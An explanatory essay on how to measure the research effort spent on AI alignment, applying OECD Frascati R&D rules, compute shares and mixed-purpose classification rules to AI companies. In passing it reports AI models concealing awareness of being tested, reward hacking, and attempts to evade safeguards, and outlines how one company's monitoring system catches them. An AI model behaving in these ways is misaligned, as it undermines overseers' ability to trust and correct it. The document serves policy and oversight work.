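# Measuring how much research effort goes into AI alignment

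## What the existing figures count and how research statistics are built

AI alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and on checking that they do. AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit organisations do this research. Statistical offices have counted scientists and research budgets for more than sixty years, but their standard classification of research fields has no entry for alignment, so it is counted under computer science. Companies, research groups and individuals have made a handful of estimates. Most of these measure AI safety research, a wider category that also includes robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs), misuse, evaluation and, in some definitions, fairness and reliability.

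The estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. One count of AI safety organisations in 2025 found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with no total to compare them with. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, put AI safety at about 2 percent of all AI articles with English titles and abstracts from 2018 to 2023. Another count found that it made up 8.3 percent of the papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

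These numbers could all be right. The first is an absolute amount and the other three are shares, and a share can stay the same while the amount of work grows. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave a share of 2 percent, based on about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Its update a year later gave the same share, based on about 45,000 articles. Safety research was growing fast, but its share didn't rise because the rest of AI research was growing fast too.

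Definitions also affect the figures, but a broader definition doesn't always produce a higher share. ETO counts research on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects, which is broad enough to include work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The conference count puts fairness and reliability in separate classes, yet its share is four times as high. This is probably because ETO divides by the whole AI literature up to 2023, while the conference count divides by the papers at two selective venues in 2026.

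### Inputs, outputs and results

The figures also count different kinds of things. People, money and compute are inputs to research. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, usually measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Papers are outputs, and safer AI systems are the result that funders of alignment research hope for.

Research inputs, outputs and results do not always rise together. A team may spend two years and a great deal of compute on a method that fails, which is a large input that yields perhaps one paper and no safer system. Someone else may have a good idea in a month. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic reports on results by assessing progress towards its charter under five headings, the first of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. Even complete success under that heading would not show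 how much the company had spent on those problems.

Effort is an input, so measuring the effort that goes into alignment means measuring what people gave up for it, such as the years researchers could have spent on something else. Estimating effort from papers requires an assumption about how much work each one takes. If 8 of every 100 AI papers are safety papers, and a safety paper takes half as much work as any other, safety accounts for about 4 percent of the work (4 units out of 96). If a safety paper takes twice as much work as any other, the share is nearly 15 percent (16 out of 108). We cannot tell from a count of papers which share is closer. The count also misses unpublished work, so if a company stopped releasing its alignment papers, its effort would seem to fall even if its staff kept doing the same work.

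National statisticians faced the same difficulty long ago and chose to count inputs. The current edition of their international standard, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), explains why outputs are hard to measure. The effects of research may take a long time to appear, often depend on other things being in place, and may benefit somebody other than the organisation that did the work. All of this applies to alignment, where measuring outputs is harder still because much of the research concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist yet.

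### The Frascati Manual

*Evolution in the collection of data on work to create new knowledge* (Kuusisto and Flowers, 2024) traces the West's interest in measuring research to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Governments already had plenty of figures, but they hadn't agreed on how to collect and combine them so that national totals were comparable. In June 1963 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, met national experts in Frascati, near Rome, and the resulting guidelines were named after the town. They grew from 60 pages to 402 in the seventh edition, published in 2015.

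The manual covers research and experimental development, or R&D, which it defines as creative and systematic work to add to the stock of knowledge and to find new applications for it. National experts agree on the guidelines by consensus, and most countries follow them, though none has to. The OECD, UNESCO and the European Union all run surveys based on the manual, and some countries have written its definition of R&D into their tax laws. The international rules for national accounts, which have treated R&D spending as investment since 2008, also rely on that definition.

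Kuusisto and Flowers quote the procedure from the first edition, which has three steps:

1. Add up the whole activity of specialised research organisations.
2. Subtract the part of that activity that is not research.
3. Add the research that goes on in other organisations, such as production plants and teaching institutions.

For alignment, the first step is to list the organisations that specialise in it and count their staff. The second is to subtract the time those staff spend on other things, such as advocacy or teaching. The third is to add people who do alignment research in organisations not on the list, for instance in a university machine-learning group or a product team at an AI company. This third step is probably the hardest, because the research isn't labelled as alignment. The 1963 edition largely left out private inventors because the data were too hard to collect. Their counterparts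 in alignment are independent researchers who live on small personal grants.

An organisation that carries out research is a performer, and the OECD sorts performers into four sectors:

- Business enterprise, which includes AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
- Government, which includes bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.
- Higher education, which covers universities and the research centres under their control, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.
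- Private non-profit, which includes independent research groups such as Redwood Research.

An organisation's legal form does not always determine its sector. A campus research centre belongs to higher education even if a charitable foundation funds it entirely. A non-profit belongs to the business sector if it sells its services on the market or exists to serve businesses, and usually to the government sector if the government controls it. This matters for alignment because several non-profits work closely with the AI companies or with the state.

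Adding the four sectors together gives a country's headline figure, gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD):

GERD = business + government + higher education + private non-profit

Each term is the amount that performers in that sector spent on in-house research during the year. Dividing GERD by gross domestic product gives the country's R&D intensity, expressed as a percentage. An estimate for alignment can have the same form, a sum over performers divided by a stated total.

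The sum works only because it counts performers. The funder, which pays for the research, may be a different organisation. If a foundation gives a university $1 million for alignment research, the foundation is the funder and the university is the performer. Adding the amounts they each report would count the same $1 million twice. The timing can also differ, since the foundation may record the whole grant in the year it signs while the university spends the money over three years. The OECD therefore recommends collecting data from performers and uses funders' reports as a complement, but warns that the two approaches yield different totals. An AI company that pays for its own alignment team is both funder and performer.

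Research statistics count people by headcount or by full-time equivalent (FTE). Headcount is the number of people who do any of the work, however little. One FTE is one person's full working year on research, so ten engineers who each spend a tenth of the year on alignment are a headcount of ten but only one FTE. The estimate of 1,100 is in FTEs. A headcount of the same field would be higher, perhaps much higher, because many machine-learning researchers work on safety only part of the time.

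Compute has no unit of its own in this system. A statistical office would record it only as spending on equipment or cloud services. In an AI company, compute is worth counting directly because it is scarce and researchers compete for it. The usual measure is a compute share, the part of a total that goes to a given use, and the total needs to be stated each time. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its compute for AI R&D. The share of all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, would be smaller unless safety work also used a good deal of compute outside R&D.

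In the AI field, capabilities research is research intended to make AI systems more capable, and mixed-purpose research serves both capabilities and alignment. The standard example of mixed-purpose research is training models on human feedback, which makes a model follow its users' intentions more closely and makes it a better product. Estimates of alignment research can change a great deal depending on how they count mixed-purpose work.

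### Who wants such a figure

Philanthropic funders want to know which work is neglected because they expect the first people in a field to take up the most promising problems, so that each additional researcher adds less. A common assumption is that benefits grow with the logarithm of effort, which makes the value of one more researcher proportional to 1/N, where N is the number already there. If N were 600 instead of 1,100, an extra researcher would be worth almost twice as much. A funder choosing between grants also needs the figure by topic, because a small field can still have crowded topics.

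Governments could also use measures of research effort to regulate AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring these companies to give a minimum share of their compute to safety research, with outside auditors checking the allocations. Because safety research is difficult to tell apart from capabilities research, the auditors would instead check whether the company had published the code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to use its safety allocation for secret improvements to its models.

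*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where the extra compute for safety research should come from. In the model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting the harm to customers and the delay to new capabilities. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed, and shifting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. In a milder scenario, it falls from 25 to 14 percent. These numbers depend on assumptions about how fast safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. To act on any model of this sort, a regulator would first have to find out how a real company splits its compute among the three uses.

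Once a number carries legal weight, companies have a reason to relabel existing work as the favoured category without changing the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, plan for this. They want a definition that could support legal or voluntary limits on capabilities compute, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work. This deliberate overcounting is sensible for a limit but would mislead a funder, who wants the best estimate. So there may be no single right figure, even for one company in one year.

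According to the OECD, governments began to set targets for R&D once standard official statistics let them compare their countries, and requests to clarify the definitions now often reflect "conflicting agendas and vested interests". The OECD does not advise on whether any particular target is good.

The public wants to know whether companies that promise to take safety seriously are doing so, and outsiders mostly have to judge by publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tracks the safety share of what AI companies publish. It reports a robust downward trend at Anthropic and concludes that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its output from around 2023. It also notes that the safety share of the work may not have changed, and that the capabilities side of the company may simply be publishing more of its work. Publication data cannot distinguish between these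 explanations, but a figure for research inputs covering several years could.

Anthropic has started to supply one. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company gives its compute allocation as one of three measures it thinks the public should have, and says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such figures. It chose compute because it considers it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The 6 percent figure covers eight days in July, too short a period to show whether the share inside the company has fallen along with the published share.

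## Separating research from testing, monitoring and other operations

Besides research, safety work at an AI company includes testing models before release, watching for misuse, responding to incidents and writing policies. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a new system for monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20 percent in computing costs. This is a large safety cost, but most of it would not count as research under the rules that statistical offices follow.

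The OECD counts an activity as R&D only if it meets five criteria at once:

- Novel: the work aims at new findings. In a company, these must be new to the business and not already in use in its industry, so copying a competitor's method does not count.
- Creative: the work rests on original ideas that are not obvious, and at least one human researcher contributes to it. Routine changes to a product do not count.
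- Uncertain: nobody can say precisely at the start what the outcome will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: somebody plans the work, budgets for it and keeps records of the process and the outcome.
- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use the new knowledge and reproduce the results.

A company can meet the last criterion while keeping its results secret, as long as it records them for its own researchers. Failed projects count too. Novelty is harder to check, because a company can't know which methods its competitors use in secret.

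In R&D, the uncertainty is about whether a project can achieve its aim at all, or what achieving it will take. An unknown result is not enough to make an activity R&D. The OECD treats routine blood tests as medical care, for example, even though nobody knows their results in advance.

The OECD also divides R&D into three types, mainly by the expected use of the results. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make new products or processes or improve existing ones. In alignment, a study of how language models represent beliefs would be basic research. A search for signs of deception inside a model would be applied research, and turning those signs into a detector fast enough for live use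 would be experimental development. Development ends when the work no longer meets the five criteria, so running the detector once it works is an operation.

### Rules for borderline cases

Research laboratories also do plenty of testing, record-keeping and administration, often with the same staff who do the research. Under the OECD's general rule, this work counts as research only if people do it primarily to support the research.

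Routine tests do not count as research even when research staff run them, but developing a new or substantially better testing method does. Data collection counts only when it is an integral part of a research project. A company's ordinary logging of customer conversations is therefore not research, even if researchers later use the logs, though a study of those logs can be.

Software is harder to classify because so much AI research consists of writing and running it. A software project counts as research if it depends on a scientific or technological advance and aims to resolve an uncertainty systematically. New security techniques can qualify, but standard security checks and routine debugging of existing systems do not.

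The rules on policy studies apply to companies as well as governments. Research that gives decision-makers a thorough knowledge of a phenomenon counts, but policy advice, legal advice and public relations do not. A team's name is not a reliable sign of whether its work counts. Statistics Canada's *Information for respondents*, the instructions for a survey of Canadian federal science spending, excludes units with "research" in their titles that mainly gather information, write speeches and prepare position papers.

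General administrative, security and maintenance staff are not research personnel, but research spending includes a proportionate share of their cost as overhead. The OECD lists security and computer services among these overheads, which matters for monitoring.

### Six activities in an AI company

Six common activities fare very differently under these rules:

| Activity | Novel | Creative | Uncertain | Systematic | Transferable | Result |
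|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing an interpretability method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Building a new test for deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Running that test before each release | Rarely | No | Only the score | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Watching deployed models for misuse | No | No | Only what turns up | Yes | Rarely | Fails |
| Red-teaming a product | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Usually | Sometimes | Disputed |
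| Writing a safety policy | No | Sometimes | No | Yes | Sometimes | Fails |

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with two parts. The first turns a model's internal activity, which is long lists of numbers, into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from that description. The two are trained together to make the recovered numbers match the originals. This training doesn't directly reward descriptions that people can understand, so the researchers couldn't be sure the method would work. They released their code, and the project meets all five criteria.

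The Anthropic team then used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This early use was still research, since it showed what the method could do. If Anthropic ran the same audit on every later model, it would become routine testing, perhaps done by the same people.

A new test for deception counts as research for the same reason that a new way of measuring temperature does. A detector for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, is a similar case. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) identifies an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and describes detectors built around it. Merely collecting known test questions into a new set has a weaker claim to being research.

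The OECD excludes routine testing from R&D, but includes the testing of prototypes and, by convention, the first three phases of clinical trials, which check that a drug is safe and effective before it goes on sale. Running the deception test before each release looks like routine testing, but a new model is also a bit like a new drug, because its developers do not know how it will behave. The rule on routine tests seems to fit better if developers use the test only to decide whether to release the model. If they use the results to change the model, the testing is part of the model's development, so its cost counts as R&D but is not evidence of a separate alignment project.

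Watching deployed models for misuse does not count as R&D under the OECD's definition, just as keeping daily temperature records does not. Such monitoring can still lead to research. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond to a model. Developing that method was research, but applying it every day would not be. The OECD also counts "feedback" R&D, which is new research needed to solve problems with a product already in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. A model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught, so the company paused access and built new tests and monitoring. If staff had fixed the problem with a minor adjustment, the OECD would class the work as trouble-shooting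 and exclude it.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Trying a list of known attacks on a new product is routine testing. Inventing a new kind of attack can be research if the team writes it up in a form that others can use on other models. Most red-teaming probably falls between these, and an outsider would need project records to separate the research from the routine testing.

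Writing a safety policy does not count as research because it directly supports a company decision. Background work for the policy may count, such as an experiment on how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology. A committee that uses the results to set a threshold is not doing research.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

OpenAI's system begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and look for problems such as data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. The system pages staff for the most serious alerts. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

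The monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, use tools. After concluding on 7 August that a newer model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the monitoring to everything Astra does with tools.

The 20 percent is a share of "the inference compute being monitored", and OpenAI says it varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce outputs. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to update the model after each round of attempts, so if inference takes half the compute of a training run, monitoring adds about 10 percent to the run.

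The overhead as a share of all R&D compute depends on how much of that compute the company monitors. Let m be monitored inference as a fraction of R&D compute before monitoring. Monitoring then takes this share of the new total:

share = 0.2m / (1 + 0.2m)

If m is 10 percent, monitoring takes about 2 percent of the total, and if m is 40 percent, it takes about 7 percent. Even if the company did nothing but monitored inference, monitoring would take a sixth of the total. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not published m. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives the 20 percent figure with the right base, but a sentence later describes it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster".

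According to Constantin, a company spokesperson described the overhead as a cost of internal research. That wouldn't make it alignment research, because the system's main purpose is to catch dangerous behaviour in time to stop it, and any new knowledge is a by-product. In the OECD's scheme, the system most resembles a security service, so its cost would count as overhead on whatever research it monitors. Much of that research is meant to make models more capable, so a statistician following the rules could record a safety cost under capabilities research.

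Some of the cost of running monitoring systems should arguably count as R&D. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers poorly understand how well they work. The OECD counts a pilot plant as R&D as long as its main purpose is to gain experience and engineering data, and a monitoring system in its first months could be similar. But a system that can halt a training run is already serving an operational purpose, so the pilot-plant rule probably covers only a small part of the running cost.

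Designing the monitors and finding out how they fail are stronger candidates to count as research. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats this work, which includes simulated attacks and red-teaming of the monitors, as separate from day-to-day monitoring. The 20 percent figure does not show how much compute goes into it.

### Reporting operations on a separate line

Leaving operations out keeps an alignment figure comparable with figures for other fields. Medical research statistics exclude routine hospital care, without implying that it is unimportant. Spending on operations also grows for different reasons than research does. If a company doubles its reinforcement learning, its monitoring bill roughly doubles too. Counting that bill as alignment research would make the company's research effort seem to rise because it was training more, even if its alignment team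 had learned nothing new.

The objection to counting only research is that it leaves out other work that reduces risk. Monitoring can prevent harm that no research paper would have prevented in time, and a company that moved fifty researchers to incident response would appear to care less about safety. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in August that the company had shifted compute "not just to alignment research, but also to these new monitoring systems". A research figure would show only part of that shift.

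Canada's government statistics suggest a way around this. Federal departments report R&D and "related scientific activities" separately, and the two add up to total spending on science and technology. Statistics Canada's *Federal Science and Technology Expenditures and Personnel* (2025) explains that the related activities include general data collection and information services. These activities accounted for 3.5 billion of the 10.3 billion Canadian dollars spent in 2014/15, according to Statistics Canada's *Federal spending by science and technology component, 2014/2015 to 2024/2025*. For 2013/14, Statistics Canada reported that 56 percent of federal science staff, measured in full-time equivalents, worked on related activities.

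An AI company could report safety operations in the same way. Dean and Larsen (2026) already separate safeguard classifiers from R&D in the compute disclosure they propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 5 for alignment research and 40 for inference that it monitors. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring that inference would take another 8 units. The company would report 5 units of alignment research, 8 of safety operations and 95 of other R&D. Alignment research would be 5 percent of R&D, and alignment research and safety operations together would be 12 percent of the 108-unit total. Calling all 13 units alignment research would overstate that research by a factor of 2.6.

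The company would have to take monitoring out of the overhead on other research to avoid counting it twice. It would also need a rule for classifying disputed activities such as red-teaming, but a misclassification would only move work from one safety line to the other, leaving their sum unchanged. The operations line measures inputs, so it would shrink if the company found a monitor that caught just as much with half the compute.

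## Deciding which research counts as alignment

Statistical offices sort research by field (what the work is about) and by objective (what the work is for). AI safety is not on the OECD's list of fields or its list of objectives.

The OECD sorts research into six broad fields, such as natural sciences and humanities, and divides these into 42 narrower ones. Two projects belong to the same field if they are similar enough in the knowledge they draw on, the problems they study, their methods and their areas of application. By these criteria, some alignment research falls outside computer science. A study of how people judge an AI system's advice might go under psychology, and an essay on machine values under philosophy.

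Governments sort their research budgets using a list of 14 objectives, including health, energy and defence. A grant for alignment research could fall under industrial technology, under defence if its purpose is military, or under the general advancement of knowledge if it fits nowhere else. Countries may use their own schemes at home, but they convert their figures to the common list when they report to the OECD. So even if one country added AI safety to its national scheme, that category would not appear in the international statistics.

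### Purpose and content

The OECD illustrates the difference between purpose and content with a defence ministry that funds research on fuel cells to power remote military sites. The research is engineering and relates to energy, but its main objective is defence. The OECD recommends classifying government budgets by main objective, because budget statistics are supposed to document what the government was trying to achieve.

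Identical work can be classified differently when researchers' purposes differ. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for officials who report aid spending, gives the example of a project that helps a health system treat diseases spread by water and by carriers such as mosquitoes. The project counts as adaptation to climate change if its designers were responding to it, but not if the project's documents never mention the climate, even though the clinics may treat the same patients.

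Research can be classified by its content or by its purpose. Suppose two teams study why a model ignores some of its instructions, one to learn whether future models will resist correction and the other to reduce customer complaints. Their work has the same content but different purposes. The usual definitions in AI mix the two approaches, defining alignment research by its content and capabilities research by its purpose, so a project can easily meet both definitions.

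Outsiders can't easily see a project's purpose, and a company has an incentive to claim a good one. The OECD also warns that a project's funders and the researchers who carry it out can see its objectives quite differently. Content is easier to check because anyone can read a published paper, but the paper may not show why the company paid for the work. The aid handbook's solution is to rely on documents used to make the funding decision. An auditor inside an AI company could do the same with project proposals, which would make it harder to relabel a project after the fact. Anyone with only publications will mostly have to classify research by its content.

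### The Emerging Technology Observatory's definition

ETO sorts research by content. It found no authoritative definition of AI safety research, so it wrote one with experts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The definition centers on the gap between an AI system's performance in development and its performance in real use, where the data may be different and people may attack the system.

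An article counts only if safety is its main subject and the connection is direct. Articles whose relevance is unclear don't count, and a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article is not enough. An article arguing that AI developers should favour utilitarian ethics probably doesn't count, but one on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably does. Work on general accuracy or efficiency probably doesn't count, although a more accurate system may also be more robust.

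ETO also lists topics that normally fall on each side of the line:

- Included: robustness, explainability, specifying goals for AI systems, alignment with human values and intentions, bias, monitoring and control, testing in deployment settings, and AI that cooperates with people or with other AI.
- Excluded: theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics means, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, studies of the AI safety field itself, and the use of AI against problems that already exist elsewhere, such as crime.

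Developers often do not state what they intend a system to do. When they do not, ETO assumes they do not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. If a credit-scoring system discriminates illegally, ETO therefore treats this as a failure of the system unless there is evidence that its developers wanted it.

The Center's staff tested the definition by using it to label research articles as AI safety or not, and ETO refined it over several rounds. ETO then trained a classifier to label papers as the staff had. Labelling by hand can show whether people can apply a definition, but not whether the definition covers the right research. ETO says its definition is deliberately broad and asks readers to treat the resulting figures as estimates.

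ETO's definition is too broad in some places and too narrow in others for measuring alignment research. It includes work on making image recognition handle noisy pictures, which has little to do with a system's aims. But papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future research, as some theoretical alignment work does, are less likely to qualify. So we can't treat alignment research as a subset of what ETO counts.

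### Safety and ethics

Including research on bias and other present harms can nearly double a count. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then classified as relevant. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

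The safety-only papers are 2.8 percent of the original collection. Adding the papers that matched both lists raises the share to 3.4 percent, and adding the ethics papers raises it to 6.3 percent. The balance would differ at other conferences, since two of the 12 conferences studied specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at who works with whom by linking coauthors among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1 percent of the links were within either the safety or the ethics community. When they instead linked papers that shared an author, the figure was 71.2 percent. Of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were within five links of each other, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were assigned at random.

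The two communities seem separate, but probably less so than 83.1 percent suggests. About half of the authors in the network (51 percent) had work that matched both keyword lists, so the result depends a lot on how the calculation treats them. Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was still 53 percent when they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration comes from the network's overall shape.

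Roytburg and Miller describe the disagreement over what alignment should include as one between control and justice. Many safety researchers fear that a very capable system will pursue the wrong objective and that people will be unable to stop it. Because this could be catastrophic, they want to solve the problem before such systems exist. For them, alignment research includes topics such as human oversight, deception and badly specified goals.

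Ethics researchers argue that AI systems already harm people, often those who are worst off, by reproducing the biases of existing data and institutions. Making a system follow its objective doesn't help if the objective serves the wrong people, so they think alignment has to include the question of whose values the system represents. Some also argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on present harms. Critics reply that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

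Defining alignment by what developers or users intend makes it a question of control rather than ethics. Under this definition, a lending model that discriminates as its bank intended is aligned, however unjust the result. If the bank didn't want the model to discriminate, fixing it is arguably alignment research even under the control definition. I think this narrower definition is more useful for measurement because it separates research on control from research on ethics, but an estimate should report fairness research on its own line so that readers who take the ethics view can add it.

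### Four rules for mixed-purpose projects

Even under an agreed definition, many projects are only partly about alignment. Suppose a $10 million project is 30 percent alignment research and 70 percent capabilities research. Established systems for counting research and aid would produce four different figures for how much of the $10 million to count as alignment.

One rule assigns a whole project to its main purpose, so a project with alignment as a secondary aim adds nothing to the alignment total. The OECD asks governments to follow this rule when they report research budgets by objective. If a government funds an aircraft project mainly for military reasons, but also to increase exports and help civil aviation, all of the money goes under defence. This avoids double counting, but a field pursued mostly as a secondary aim of other projects would look almost empty. Countries can also record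 secondary objectives, which lets analysts check how much the results depend on the rule.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, counts every project in full in each category it belongs to. Under that rule, the example counts as $10 million. NIH describes an imaginary project, "Depression in older men with diabetes", which could appear under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. If it cost $1 million, it would add $1 million to each of the four. The agency says that leaving the project out of any category would make that category's list incomplete, and that it has no accurate and uniform way to divide the cost. Because the 332 categories in NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) overlap, their amounts don't add up to the agency's research funding.

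The NIH uses software to categorize projects by comparing their descriptions with a list of terms for each category. A faint connection isn't enough for inclusion, so basic research on the blood-brain barrier may not appear under every disease it could help treat. For alignment, this method would produce a good list of relevant projects, but it would overstate the effort and reward researchers for putting the right words in their project summaries.

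Dividing the cost in proportion gives $3 million. The UK's Health Research Classification System uses a version of this approach. Before British funders created it in 2004, each could say how much it spent on cancer research, but their definitions, methods and timescales differed, according to *Health research*, a page from Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC). Alignment is in much the same position today. The MRC explains that each award gets codes for the type of research and for up to five of 21 areas of health. Two coders independently classified every award for the first national analysis, according to *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data* (Carter, Sherbon and Viney, 2016). The latest analysis, *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023), from the UKCRC, a partnership of British research organisations, covers more than 23,500 projects from 173 funders.

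In practice, dividing a project among research topics can be crude. *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme* (2021), an evaluation of a British medical research programme, divided each project equally among its health codes. A project with four codes counted as 25 percent for each, whatever its actual focus. By that method, a $10 million project with one code for alignment and one for capabilities would count as $5 million of alignment research, even if only $3 million went to alignment.

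The OECD's aid database allows up to ten purpose codes per project, with a percentage for each. AI research could be divided the same way, but somebody would have to estimate the percentages, and for a lot of this research there may be no correct figure. If a single training run serves both alignment and another purpose, neither purpose has a separate cost.

Climate aid has a rougher method that doesn't require an exact share. Donor countries label their aid projects with "Rio markers", named after the UN conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification. Each marker has three possible scores:

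- Principal: the donor would not have funded the project without this objective.
- Significant: the project has other main aims, but the donor designed or adjusted it to help meet this objective.
- Not targeted: the donor examined the project and found that it does not pursue the objective in any significant way.

A project that merely avoids harm, obeys environmental law or follows ordinary good practice will usually get the lowest score.

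The markers do not measure money, so donors choose their own rates for converting them into amounts. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) covers 30 donors, 20 of which mainly use fixed rates when they report climate finance to the UN. Nearly all of these 20 count principal projects in full, and most count 30 to 50 percent of the cost of significant ones. At a rate of 40 percent, the $10 million project counts as $4 million. At the rates donors reported, it would count as $3 million in Canada, $5 million in Germany and the full $10 million in Poland.

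These fixed rates may be too generous. The French development agency evaluates its projects one by one, and its most common climate shares for significant projects were 22 and 23 percent. In Finland they were 10 and 20 percent. The Netherlands normally counts 40 percent, but the shares ranged from 1 to 27 percent for a few large programmes that it assessed individually. The countries assessed different projects, so this is only weak evidence.

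The rules also respond differently if the alignment share of the $10 million project rises from 30 to 60 percent:

| Rule | Existing use | Counted at 30% alignment | Counted at 60% alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose only | Government research budgets | $0 | $10 million |
| Full credit in every category | NIH disease categories | $10 million | $10 million |
| Proportional division | UK health research, usually with rougher shares | $3 million | $6 million |
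| Graded marker, with 40% for secondary aims | Climate aid | $4 million | $10 million |

The last column is based on the assumption that alignment is a project's main purpose if it makes up at least half of the project. The French development agency uses the same threshold to turn its percentages into markers.

### Human feedback and interpretability

To train a model on human feedback, a developer asks people to compare the model's answers and trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

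If a product team does this mixed-purpose work, none of it counts as alignment under the main-purpose rule, and all of it counts under the NIH rule. Proportional division requires a percentage that probably nobody in the company knows. The marker system at least relies on questions that people can answer, which are whether the company would have done the work without the alignment aim and whether that aim changed the design.

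Companies would have done most product training anyway, so alignment is not its principal aim. Alignment could still be a significant aim, for example if the team redesigned the training to stop the model from flattering users. A team that only applies the company's usual method would get no credit, and its work may not be research at all. But a study of whether human feedback still works when the model knows more than the people judging it could well have alignment as its principal aim. Research on human feedback therefore does not all belong in one category.

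Interpretability research is also hard to classify. ETO's definition normally includes explainability, and Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics and safety researchers both want to make models less opaque. Ethics researchers want to explain a model's decisions to the people affected, and safety researchers want to inspect its internal workings.

A project to find signs of deception inside a model would count in full under all four rules if that was its only purpose. Another team might use similar tools to find parts it can remove from a model to make it cheaper to run. That project would not count under a purpose-based rule, though a classifier based only on methods might include it. A general tool for tracing a model's errors falls between the two, because it could help engineers improve a product and help auditors find hidden aims.

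Markers reflect a project's purpose at the time of funding, so a project on deception would still count as alignment research if engineers later used its results to make models more capable. This is reasonable for measuring effort but not results.

### A narrow, a middle and a broad figure

No single rule suits every use, so I think anyone who measures alignment research should publish three figures:

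- Narrow: projects that would not have gone ahead without their alignment aim, counted in full.
- Middle: the narrow figure plus a stated share of the projects in which alignment is a real but secondary aim.
- Broad: both groups of projects, counted in full.

All three come from one formula. Let N be the cost of projects whose main aim is alignment, M the cost of projects in which it is a secondary aim, and c the share of M that counts:

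figure = N + cM

The narrow figure sets c at 0 and the broad figure sets it at 1. Suppose a company with a $100 million research budget spends $5 million on the first group and $20 million on the second. Its narrow figure is $5 million and its broad figure is $25 million. At the 40 percent rate from climate aid, the middle figure is $13 million. At 20 percent, closer to what France and Finland found, it is $9 million. If the company publishes N and M separately, readers can choose their own rate. The same formula works for researchers' time or compute.

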